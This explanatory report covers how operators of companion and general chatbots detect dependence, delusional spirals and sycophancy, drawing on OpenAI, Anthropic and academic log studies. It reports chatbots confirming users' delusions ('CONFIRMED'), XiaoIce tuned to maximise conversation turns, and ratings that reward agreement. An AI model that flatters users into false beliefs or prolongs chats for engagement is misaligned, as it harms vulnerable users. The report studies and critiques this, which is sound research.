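# How operators of companion chatbots monitor users, intervene and control personas, and how well it works

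## Companion chatbots and what their operators can see and change

A companion chatbot is one that people use for a continuing social or emotional relationship. It may play a friend, a partner, a confidant or a character in a story that runs for months. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose, while others find that customers use their general assistant this way. The operator, the company that runs the service, can change the underlying model, the chatbot's rules and the user interface, and it usually has a record of the conversations. Even so, patterns appear that no operator designed, such as dependence on the chatbot or false beliefs that user and chatbot build up together.

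Companionship is a minority use of chatbots. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 16% used them for casual conversation and 12% for support or advice. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) cites a far higher estimate, that 72% of US teenagers interacted with an "AI companion" in April and May 2025. The estimates probably differ because the surveys counted different things, since many people who talk to a character do not want a relationship with it.

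### Three kinds of service

The company Luka released Replika in 2017 and counted more than 40 million users by 2025. Each user gets one companion, which they can customise. The free version plays a friend, while paying users can choose a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Luka in effect manages variations of a single persona (the consistent character, tone and claimed identity that a chatbot presents).

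On Character.AI, users write the personas, the operator's model plays them, and anyone can chat with them unless the creator restricts access. Kieserman and colleagues put the platform at over 20 million active users and 18 million characters. In their random sample of 1,000 English-language characters, the median character had about 800 exchanges with users, while the median among the 1,468 most popular was close to 29 million. Staff could read the definitions of the few thousand busiest characters, which probably account for a good part of all conversation, but millions of others would go unread. Chai, a rival service that works similarly, hosts about 5 million characters, according to its *Prompt Guiding Explained*, and invites outside developers to submit the models that play them.

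ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, and Doubao, made by the Chinese company ByteDance, are general assistants that some people use as companions. In May 2024, Doubao had 26 million monthly users, who had made over 8 million custom characters. By June 2026 it had 382 million monthly users, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*. The operator of a general assistant has to identify companion users among a much larger number of people who use it for other things, such as homework or recipes.

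User counts for these services need careful interpretation. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, describes its chief executive's sworn declaration to the court. According to the declaration, the service has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. A separate filing gives a figure of about 163 million current and past users. Rijo notes that the company had spent several months from October 2025 removing under-18s' access to open-ended chat, and that the declaration does not make clear whether its averages come from before or after that change.

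### How a reply comes about

A language model writes the reply. It is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next, then trained further to bring its replies closer to what people want. The model does not normally learn from a conversation while it is happening. Its apparent memory is text that other software sends it again with every message.

That software assembles a prompt, the full text the model receives before it answers. James Groeneveld, in *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计* ("Prompt design at Character.AI"), lists what goes into one: the character, the type of chat, attributes of the user, the persona the user has adopted, pinned memories, the chat history and any experiment the company is running. Character.AI built billions of such prompts a day. To make a character there, a creator must supply only a name and a greeting, but may add a tagline,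 a description and a longer definition. A Chai character consists of a name, a text about its personality and an example conversation. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* describes Lorebook, a feature Character.AI has been testing that lets creators attach places and backstories that carry across chats.

Filters can then screen what the user writes, what the model answers, or what a creator types into the character form. A simple filter checks for forbidden words, and a more capable one uses a second model to classify text by its meaning. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI ran a keyword filter on new characters, but still found a character whose description called it a paedophile. It was still there several months after they reported it.

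A persona is mostly text in the chatbot's prompt, which also contains everything the user and chatbot have written since the conversation began. The prompt may have only a few paragraphs describing the persona, but hundreds of messages that steer the chatbot toward different behavior.

### Where an operator can act

Each stage of this process gives the operator something to change and something to watch.

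| Control point | What the operator can change | What it can observe there |
|---|---|---|
| Training | General tone, habits and refusals, for every character at once | User ratings, test results, samples of past chats |
| Instructions | Persona text and house rules in each prompt | The creator's text, and which version each user received |
| Memory | What the software stores and puts back into later prompts | Saved facts, and how a relationship changes over weeks |
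| Filters | Which messages to block, replace or rewrite | Each flagged message and the rule that caught it |
| Routing | Which model answers, for instance a more cautious one | The signal behind the switch, and the user's reaction |
| Interface | Break reminders, warnings, crisis links, notifications | Session length, time of day, which notices people dismiss |
| Account limits | Age limits, time caps, suspension | Age signals, payments, total use across characters |
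| Withdrawal | Removal of a character, a feature or the whole service | Complaints, departures, attempts to rebuild a lost character |

Training has the broadest effect and takes the longest. Researchers can also shift a trait while the model runs by adding a "steering vector" to the numbers inside it. The other measures are quicker, and many are cruder. In December 2024, Character.AI began routing minors to a separate model and notifying users after an hour of continuous chat. Less than a year later, it began limiting minors' accounts by removing open-ended chat altogether. ByteDance went straight to withdrawal in July 2026, when new Chinese rules on emotional dependence took effect.

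When users create the characters, the operator still controls the model and the filters, but a user writes the persona. Kieserman and colleagues note that this text records only how its creator wants the character to behave. The operator has to test the character or read its chats to learn how it actually behaves. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) tested 16 popular platforms from the outside, using 5,000 questions in 16 safety categories. They concluded in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* that the sector has a critical safety deficit.

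The chats are an intimate record that can outlast the company that collected it. Character.AI's bankruptcy sale raised the question of who would receive the histories of roughly 21 million US accounts, more than 2 million of them belonging to minors, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The Character.AI Team (2026) said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that user data would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and histories, but that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. At the start of December 2026, the sale still needed a judge's approval.

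An operator can see a user's conversations with its chatbot, but not whether the user has stopped meeting friends or talks to another chatbot elsewhere, unless the user mentions it. It also cannot take every message at face value. Kieserman and colleagues found that people came to Character.AI largely for romantic role-play and storytelling, so a user who declares love may be playing a character. Nguyen and colleagues studied 155 transcripts donated by Replika and Character.AI users and set aside 41 because they consisted only of role-played stories.

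### The patterns at issue

Nguyen and colleagues define emotional reliance as the extent to which a user turns to an AI for emotional support and regulation, and they do not regard it as harmful in itself. It becomes emotional overreliance when it is compulsive (the user cannot stop), exclusive (the user has no other way to calm down), or erodes the user's autonomy (the user hands important judgments to the chatbot). They chose these qualities over a measure of intensity because any cut-off would require someone to decide how much comfort from a machine is too much. They also separate overreliance, which concerns how a person uses the chatbot, from relational harm, which concerns what happens to the person as a result. Either can occur without the other, so an operator that treats every devoted user as harmed will interfere with many people who are fine.

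A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot strengthen each other's false beliefs. A likely contributor is sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of accuracy or the user's interests. Ordinary training can produce sycophancy. Developers commonly collect people's judgments of which replies are better, train a second program to predict those judgments, and then adjust the model so that its replies score well. If people prefer agreement, even slightly, the model learns to agree. Direct feedback from users, such as the one to four stars that Character.AI users can give a reply, may add to the effect, because users who hold a false belief will tend to reward replies that confirm it.

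Persona drift is a chatbot's gradual move away from its intended persona during a conversation. A Doubao user interviewed by Sixth Tone had modelled a character on a former boyfriend. Over some 35,000 messages, it became more attentive than he had been, and she came to value it above her real memories. This kind of drift is hard for operators to detect through user complaints, because the user may prefer the new version.

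Outside their chats, users swap characters and advice on forums, compare experiences after an update, and sometimes act together. Kieserman and colleagues drew on seven Reddit communities whose members discuss Character.AI and similar chatbots, including a small one for people who call themselves addicted. Doubao users who had lost their characters, for example, protested together on the social network Xiaohongshu. An operator that reads only its own chat logs will miss most of this activity.

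### Detecting a pattern among millions of users

No staff could read all these conversations, so operators depend on classifiers, which are programs that label a message, a conversation or a user as showing a given pattern or not. A classifier's precision is the share of flagged cases that actually show the pattern, and its recall is the share of cases with the pattern that it flags. Interpreting either figure also requires the base rate, which is how common the pattern is in the whole population.

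Suppose that a service has 12 million users, one in a thousand of whom is in a delusional spiral, and that a classifier catches 90% of real cases while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It finds 10,800 of the 12,000 real cases but also wrongly flags about 120,000 people, so its precision, the share of flagged users who are real cases, is only about 8%. With base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f, precision is rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). Perfect recall would raise precision in this example to just 9%, whereas a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise it to 47%. A false flag does little harm if it only triggers a break reminder, but if it leads to a suspension, it may cut someone off from their main source of comfort.

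The choice of what to label matters as much as the accuracy of the labels. Nguyen and colleagues observe that most safety tests judge one reply at a time, for instance by checking whether a model refuses to give instructions for self-harm. Such tests can miss harm that builds up over many replies. A single warm reply to a lonely person may be entirely appropriate, but a test can also pass every one of hundreds of replies that each encourage the person to withdraw a little further from friends.

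### XiaoIce and the engagement target

An operator also has to want the change. Microsoft's XiaoIce, a social chatbot launched in China in 2014, is an early case that its designers described with unusual candor. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) report 660 million users by July 2018, a figure that counts subscribers. They designed XiaoIce for long-term emotional connection and measured success by the number of conversation turns per session. Formally, the system picks a skill or a reply at each turn, the user's response supplies a reward, and the aim is to find the policy that maximizes the expected number of turns. The average rose from 5 in the first generation to 23 in the fourth, where it stayed. In their own user study, conversations between people averaged 9 turns.

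The team also used data to choose the persona. They labelled millions of users as "desired" or not, according to whether their conversations contained swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests. Most of the desired users were young women, so the team made the Chinese XiaoIce an affectionate, humorous eighteen-year-old girl.

Zhou and colleagues knew that a bot could use tricks to meet such a target. It can lengthen a conversation by repeatedly asking what the user means, but people then stop coming back. The researchers therefore averaged over one to six months, and they added practical skills that shortened conversations in the hope of earning trust. These choices guard against boring or irritating users but offer little protection against dependence, because dependent users keep returning and a turn at four in the morning counts the same as any other. The longest text conversation lasted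 29 hours and 33 minutes, over 7,151 turns, and the researchers list it among the evidence that XiaoIce was achieving its goal of long-term relationships.

XiaoIce's designers warned that a personality too perfect to exist in a human could leave users addicted, and asked whether a user should remain in control while isolating herself by talking only to XiaoIce. Their remedies were a 30-minute timeout on each session and a suggestion to go to bed if a user tried to start a long session at 2 a.m. When XiaoIce detected extremely negative emotion in a message, it could launch a skill called "Comforting Me for 33 Days", which ran in more than 50 million sessions. The designers classified this skill as "deep engagement". An operator can use the same detector to direct a distressed person to outside help or to keep the person talking, but measuring success by turns per session gives the operator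 an incentive to prolong the conversation.

Present-day operators have comparable incentives, though some of them conflict. Character.AI introduced advertising in mid-2025, and Rijo reports that by August 2026 it brought in about $2.5 million of the company's $5.3 million monthly revenue. Advertising generally brings in more money the longer people stay, whereas a flat subscription does not, and every extra message uses computing power, which made up 45% of the company's costs. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors while building up its advertising business, so commercial pressure alone did not determine that decision. Still, a break reminder that works reduces the user time such a company can sell to advertisers.

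## Operators' logs: how common the patterns are

OpenAI and Anthropic have used their logs to estimate how often conversations with ChatGPT and Claude show signs of trouble. Most people do not use these general assistants as companions, so the companies' classifiers would probably flag a much larger share of users on a companion service such as Replika.

### From a definition to a percentage

The operator first has to define what it is looking for. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company writes detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and good and bad replies. Its taxonomy for emotional reliance separates healthy engagement from signs that a user is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Nguyen and colleagues call a similar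 pattern overreliance.

The operator then turns the definition into a classifier, usually by giving a language model a written question and a piece of conversation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, describes 25 such classifiers. One checks whether the assistant's message uses a pet name such as "honey", and the model outputs yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence. If a relevant one returns yes, the program runs narrower classifiers. Twelve of these cover the user's messages, six cover the assistant's and two cover exchanges between them. Running the broad classifiers first saves a lot of computing because most chats have little emotional content, but the program never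 runs the narrower classifiers on chats that the broad ones miss.

Small samples also make estimates of rare patterns unreliable. In a random sample of 10,000 chats, a pattern with a true rate of 0.07% would appear about seven times, and chance could easily make that four or ten. A sample of a million or more nearly removes this problem, but it doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes.

An operator that accurately knows its classifier's recall (r) and false-alarm rate (f) can correct its estimate of how common a pattern is. If the classifier flags a share p of cases, the true share is (p − f) / (r − f).

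The operator must also choose whether to count messages, conversations or weekly users, because the resulting shares can differ severalfold for the same behavior. Phang and colleagues note that if one flagged message is enough to flag a conversation, long conversations will produce more false positives, since each message is another chance for an error. For their analysis of live ChatGPT traffic, they had the model judge each conversation as a whole.

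### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the same share show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added together. With more than 800 million weekly users, the first two groups come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

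The estimates are much lower as shares of messages, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.03% for attachment. The message figure for suicide, 0.05%, includes both implicit and explicit signs, so it covers a broader range of signs than the user figure.

OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in method can change the numbers significantly, and later estimates may not be comparable. By the formula above, if the classifier behind the 0.07% figure has a recall of 90% and never raises a false alarm, the true share is about 0.08%. With the same recall, if it wrongly flags just one user in 2,000, the true share is about 0.02%. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but its post gives neither the precision nor the recall of its classifiers. The figures are therefore best read as orders of magnitude. Even 0.02%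 would mean well over 100,000 people a week.

A weekly rate also doesn't measure how many people are affected over a year. If the same users show signs of attachment every week, the yearly number is close to the weekly one, but if most show them only during a bad week, it is many times higher, though the typical case is probably less serious. An operator could find out which is true by following accounts over time, as the OpenAI and MIT study did on a small scale.

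### A small group of heavy users

Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without anyone reading the conversations. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT in real time, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. Each day, they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages and added anyone new to a group of "power users" that they followed over time. They compared this group with a random sample of voice users.

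Power users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group, and some, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often. The differences among power users were larger still. Of the roughly 6,000 whose conversations were mostly in English, most triggered a typical classifier rarely or almost never. In the top tenth, the classifiers fired regularly, and for a few people they fired in more than half of all conversations. This group would be almost invisible in an average across users. An operator looking for overreliance should therefore rank accounts by how much of their use is emotional, since total use alone is a poor guide even among the heaviest users.

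For each user with at least 14 days of use, the researchers then fitted a straight line to the daily share of flagged conversations. Most lines were flat or sloped downward, while a small group's sloped upward. This counts against the idea that heavy use generally leads to increasingly emotional use, at least over three months. The evidence is weakened, however, because people entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, and behavior that is extreme on one day tends to be more ordinary later, whatever the chatbot does. Phang and colleagues also could not tell whether the upward slopes came from the model's behavior or from events in users' lives.

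The researchers checked the classifiers against what users said about themselves. OpenAI received 4,076 responses to a short pop-up survey, about 400 of them from users whose conversations the researchers could also analyze. Users who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had more conversations flagged for affection, seeking support and attributing human qualities to the chatbot. This suggests the classifiers detect something real, but people chose whether to answer, and the researchers describe the results as descriptive statistics rather than precise readings of individual conversations.

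### Clio: finding patterns nobody asked about

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns that nobody had defined in advance, which a classifier cannot do, and to do this without showing private conversations to its staff. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

Clio starts with a sample of conversations. A language model reads each one and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants, with instructions to leave out private details. Another program converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups the answers into clusters. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again with instructions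 to leave out private details, and an automated auditor removes any summary that still contains some. Clio then arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. Analyzing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

To test the sorting, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, against 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio can identify topics, but judging whether a user is lonely or a chatbot sycophantic is a different task. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) cautions against citing the original accuracy figures for such judgments.

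The appendix also warns against using clusters to measure how common harms are. The prompt that writes the summaries favors clear descriptions of harmful behavior, so a cluster's label tends to reflect its worst conversations, and ordinary agreement with a user can be labeled "uncritical sycophancy". If a researcher asks the model to find a problem in every chat, it will find one in every chat. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic advises counting with classifiers that have fixed categories, and using clusters to understand what those categories contain.

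Clio can still expose weaknesses in the classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues used a model to rate conversations for concerning content, and across clusters its ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with the flags from Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. But the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and they wrongly flagged conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Fiction evidently caused both missed and false flags, which matters for companion services because much of the conversation on them is role-play.

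The privacy protections described above apply when Anthropic uses Clio for research. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final audit, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts. An operator that wants to help a particular user needs the safety version, because the research version is designed to prevent anyone from finding that user. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic does not automatically act against accounts based on clusters alone.

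### How the definition changes the number

Anthropic's estimates of personal use depend heavily on what it counts. In June 2025, it counted conversations as "affective" if people sought interpersonal advice, coaching, counseling, companionship, or sexual or romantic role-play for emotional or psychological reasons. ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support* reports that these made up 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

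A newer study instead counted conversations seeking personal guidance, in which people ask what they themselves should do. Anthropic took 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept roughly 639,000 after filtering for unique users. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that about 6% of these sought personal guidance, most often about health (27%) or careers (26%), with relationships at 12%. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that personal use doubled in a year. A question about whether to accept a job offer counts as guidance but need not be emotional, and filtering for unique users reduces the weight of people who talk to Claude every day, who are the most likely to use it as a companion.

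The 2026 study also measured sycophancy, using a classifier that checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise proportionate and spoke frankly. Sycophantic behavior appeared in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). In these two areas, the user's account is often the only evidence, or no evidence could settle the matter, so there is little to stop a model that tends to agree from doing so.

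### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, the most detailed log study so far, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's tools to analyze 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They examined whether conversations could leave people "situationally disempowered". People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

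A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, the risk of disempowerment that a conversation creates. They rated this risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. Disempowerment potential takes three forms.

| Form of potential | What the user risks | What counts as severe | Most common mechanism | Typical course within a chat |
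|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Forming false beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | Sycophantic agreement | Escalates |
| Value judgment distortion | Adopting the AI's moral views in place of their own | The user systematically hands over moral judgment | Verdicts on people's character | Stays stable |
| Action distortion | Acting against their own values | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Complete scripts for messages | Stays stable |

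They also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowering in themselves: treating the AI as an authority, being attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable, for instance during a mental health crisis.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest, and Clio's clustering produced descriptions of what happened in the flagged ones. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but the scale has only four levels, so the two could still often disagree on whether a case was "moderate" or "severe". The screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations and wrongly discarded the rest.

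Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two forms were rarer at the severe level, but each still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about 1 in 300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

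Software development made up about 40% of the conversations in these averages, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any form, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The 8% figure is the best available indication of what a companion service's operator might find, although people who ask Claude about a relationship with another person are a different group from people in a relationship with a chatbot.

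The clusters of severe reality distortion closely resemble delusional spirals. In some, users described ordinary events as proof of surveillance, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, users claimed to be prophets or divine beings, and Claude treated the claims as literally true. Claude rarely invented claims outright. More often, a user looked for confirmation, received it and built a larger claim on it. Users seldom tested their beliefs against reality.

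Claude users also formed attachments more often associated with companion services. In one cluster, they gave the AI a name, an anniversary and a shared history, and wrote "memory files" to preserve its identity across conversations. In more than half of these cases, users explicitly described the relationship as real rather than role-play. In all conversations with moderate or severe attachment, taken together, most people were attached to the AI system itself rather than to a character they had constructed. Conversations with more severe attachment showed disempowerment potential more often, and that potential more often appeared to lead to actual harm.

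Sharma and colleagues looked for such harm in users' own words, for example when someone acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. They consider these lower bounds, since someone who regrets a decision has no reason to return and tell the chatbot. Most people who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and kept believing them.

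### Why the rate rose

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so to study trends over a longer period, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the period, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10% throughout. The amplifying factors, particularly vulnerability, also became more common.

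A shift toward personal topics explains at most part of the increase. Those topics became more common, but the rate also rose within them. New models are another possible explanation, because the increase began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025. Sharma and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, since the rate rose over several months instead of jumping on the release date.

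The remaining explanations concern users. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have begun to leave ratings. It may also be that as models improve, fewer people give a thumbs down because code failed, so personal conversations make up more of the rated sample even if nothing about them has changed. The data cannot separate these explanations. An operator could narrow them down by running an older and a newer model on the same recent conversations. This would hold the users constant, but it would miss any change in how people respond to the new model.

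### What users approve of

In the same ratings, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs up more often than the average conversation. This was true of all three forms and consistent across topics.

Among conversations where harm seemed to have occurred, those in which users had adopted false beliefs still had above-average approval. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted moral judgments that were not their own, probably because the signs of harm often included regret. Users can penalize a chatbot for harm they notice, but someone who has just accepted a false belief thinks the conversation went well and rates it accordingly.

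Training on such ratings would therefore reward a model for confirming false beliefs, and collecting more ratings would not correct the error. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows that the concern is practical. Sharma and colleagues allow for a more benign reading, that some people simply want to defer to an adviser, which does no harm when the advice is accurate and fits the person's values. They also have no data on how the same users would have rated a less compliant reply, which would settle the matter.

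The researchers then tested a preference model, the program that predicts human judgments during training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the reply it scored highest. Choosing from more replies is equivalent to training harder on the model's preferences, but it did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it did not show the bias found in the raw ratings. It did not reduce the problem either, so an operator that wants less of this behavior has to add a training signal aimed at it. The program that graded the replies was inconsistent, and the true effect could be smaller than the measured one.

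### What happens between and after chats

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation on its own, partly for privacy reasons, so they could see a belief escalate within one chat but not a user who returned every night for a month. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyzes the case of Allan Brooks, who spent nearly a month in conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. The transcripts run to more than a million words, and OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in them. A random sample of chats would probably contain at most one fragment of this history, whereas a running count of flags on his account would have made him stand out.

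Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports Anthropic's finding that long counseling or coaching conversations occasionally turn into companionship, even though the person had not come for that. A classifier that assigns one purpose to each such conversation will record either the original purpose or the companionship, but not both.

Logs also leave out what happens outside the conversation. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at a large medical center in which 61% of "AI psychosis" cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis. Doctors can establish that from a patient's history, but an operator sees only alarming messages and cannot tell whether the person who wrote them later recovered, entered a hospital or was writing fiction. OpenAI's 0.07% is therefore an estimate of how many people write messages that look like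 psychosis or mania. Nobody has published data linking such messages to medical records, which would show how many of these people are ill.

### Outside access and privacy

Operators decide which patterns to define, which logs to search and which results to publish. Releasing their methods makes these choices easier to check. Phang and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both released their classifier prompts, which other operators could run on their own logs. Anthropic has also let outsiders choose the questions. Its *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic could object for reasons such as privacy and accuracy, but had no other say over the findings. The Oxford group's early results fit the approval data. Warmth from Claude was associated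 with more positive users, and refusal or disagreement with users pushing back.

The outside groups saw only summaries and totals, so they could not check a surprising result against the conversations behind it. This was a handicap because results were sensitive to how a researcher worded a question. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading.

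Summaries may also expose users' private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained artificial medical chats. They did not attack Anthropic's live system or obtain any real user's data. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats, and were almost always right when they claimed to have found it. Clio's automated privacy audit failed to detect major leaks. The share of vulnerable chats fell as the total number of chats in the system grew.

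Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and told the researchers about protections it was exploring. It also commissioned a privacy team at Imperial College London, which spent two weeks trying and failing to identify users from the pilot's published results. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic had considered this general kind of attack and judged it far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. The two sides therefore disagree about how much effort an attacker would make, and the audit does not resolve this. Annamalai and colleagues argue that only formal privacy guarantees, which set a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one person, would be enough.

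Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. That should make individuals harder to identify, but it will also remove more small clusters, and severe dependence and delusional spirals are rare enough to be among them.

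## Transcripts labelled by people: how well detectors work

OpenAI published its prevalence estimates without the precision or recall of the classifiers behind them. To measure either, someone has to label a sample of messages and compare the labels with the classifier's output. Outside researchers have done this with conversations that users donated. Their samples are small because few people will share months of intimate chats, but some come from Character.AI and Replika, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's log studies do not cover.

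### Overreliance in 114 donated conversations

Nguyen and colleagues drew on an earlier survey of 303 adult users of the two services, 130 of whom had donated usable transcripts. After removing pure role-play, they had 114 conversations from 110 people aged 18 to 76.

The Taxonomy of Relational Risks, compiled from published research, lists 14 user behaviors that may point to overreliance and 35 kinds of harm that can arise in a relationship with a chatbot. Three to five coders labelled each conversation independently, message by message. They then reviewed the combined labels and kept those that a majority supported. Harm had to be linked to the chatbot, so distress about a family quarrel that the user merely described did not count.

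At least one of the 14 behaviors appeared in 63.2% of conversations, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. The coders found harm in 12 conversations, or 10.5%. Five conversations contained 61% of the messages showing any of these behaviors, a concentration similar to the one among ChatGPT's heaviest voice users.

The 63.2% figure is not a rate of overreliance, because nearly two-thirds of the labels are for sharing private details or treating the chatbot as a real companion, and many people do both without problems. The researchers emphasize compulsion and exclusivity in their definition of overreliance, and the behaviors closest to that definition were among the rarest.

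| Behavior | Messages | Conversations | Best detector's precision | Best detector's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares private life | 608 | 35 | 79% | 91% |
| Treats the chatbot as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 63% | 79% |
| Trusts its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 89% | 94% |
| Depends on it for comfort | 178 | 16 | 79% | 78% |
| Defers to it on emotional judgments | 87 | 13 | 100% | 87% |
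| Calls it uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 | 100% | 92% |
| Feels less need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 | none detected | 0% |
| Keeps returning despite trying to stop | 1 | 1 | none detected | 0% |

The detectors were three openly available language models, Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 4.7, which the researchers ran locally to keep the chats private. For each behavior, a model received a definition, rules for borderline cases and, in some setups, seven worked examples. It then read one message, with up to five messages on either side for context, and answered yes or no.

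Nguyen and colleagues called a detector satisfactory if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, reached 0.70 and it also did well on messages without the behavior. Twelve of the 14 behaviors had at least one satisfactory detector. No setup found either of the other two, which were also the rarest. One of them, compulsive return, is probably a poor target for a text classifier because the evidence is when and how often someone comes back. Operators have that information in their login records, but the researchers had only the transcripts.

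These successes somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. For each behavior, the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of model and prompt and reported the best one, which they chose and scored on the same conversations. The detectors could also read messages that came after the one they were judging, which a live system could do only by waiting. One perfect score, for detecting users who said the chatbot made them feel less alone, is based on seven messages in four conversations.

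### From a test set to a million messages

The test contained four messages without the behavior for every one with it. This let Nguyen and colleagues compare rare and common behaviors on equal terms, but they warn that precision measured this way does not carry over to real traffic, where most of these behaviors are much rarer.

Suppose such a test has 100 messages with the behavior and 400 without it, and a detector reaches 90% precision and 90% recall. It flags 90 of the 100 messages with the behavior. Since those are 90% of its flags, it also flags 10 of the 400 others, a false-alarm rate of 2.5%.

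If the behavior occurred in 0.5% of real messages, the detector's precision would fall from 90% to about 15%. A million messages would contain 5,000 cases, of which the detector would catch 4,500, but it would also wrongly flag 2.5% of the other 995,000 messages, or about 24,900. That rate is plausible, since in the donated conversations deference occurred in 0.7% of users' messages, and claims that the chatbot was irreplaceable occurred in 0.1%.

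A reviewer who spent one minute on each of the 29,400 flagged messages would need 490 hours, or about 12 working weeks. The detector would still have missed 500 real cases. Character.AI, which has built billions of prompts in a day, would produce a million messages in a couple of minutes or less.

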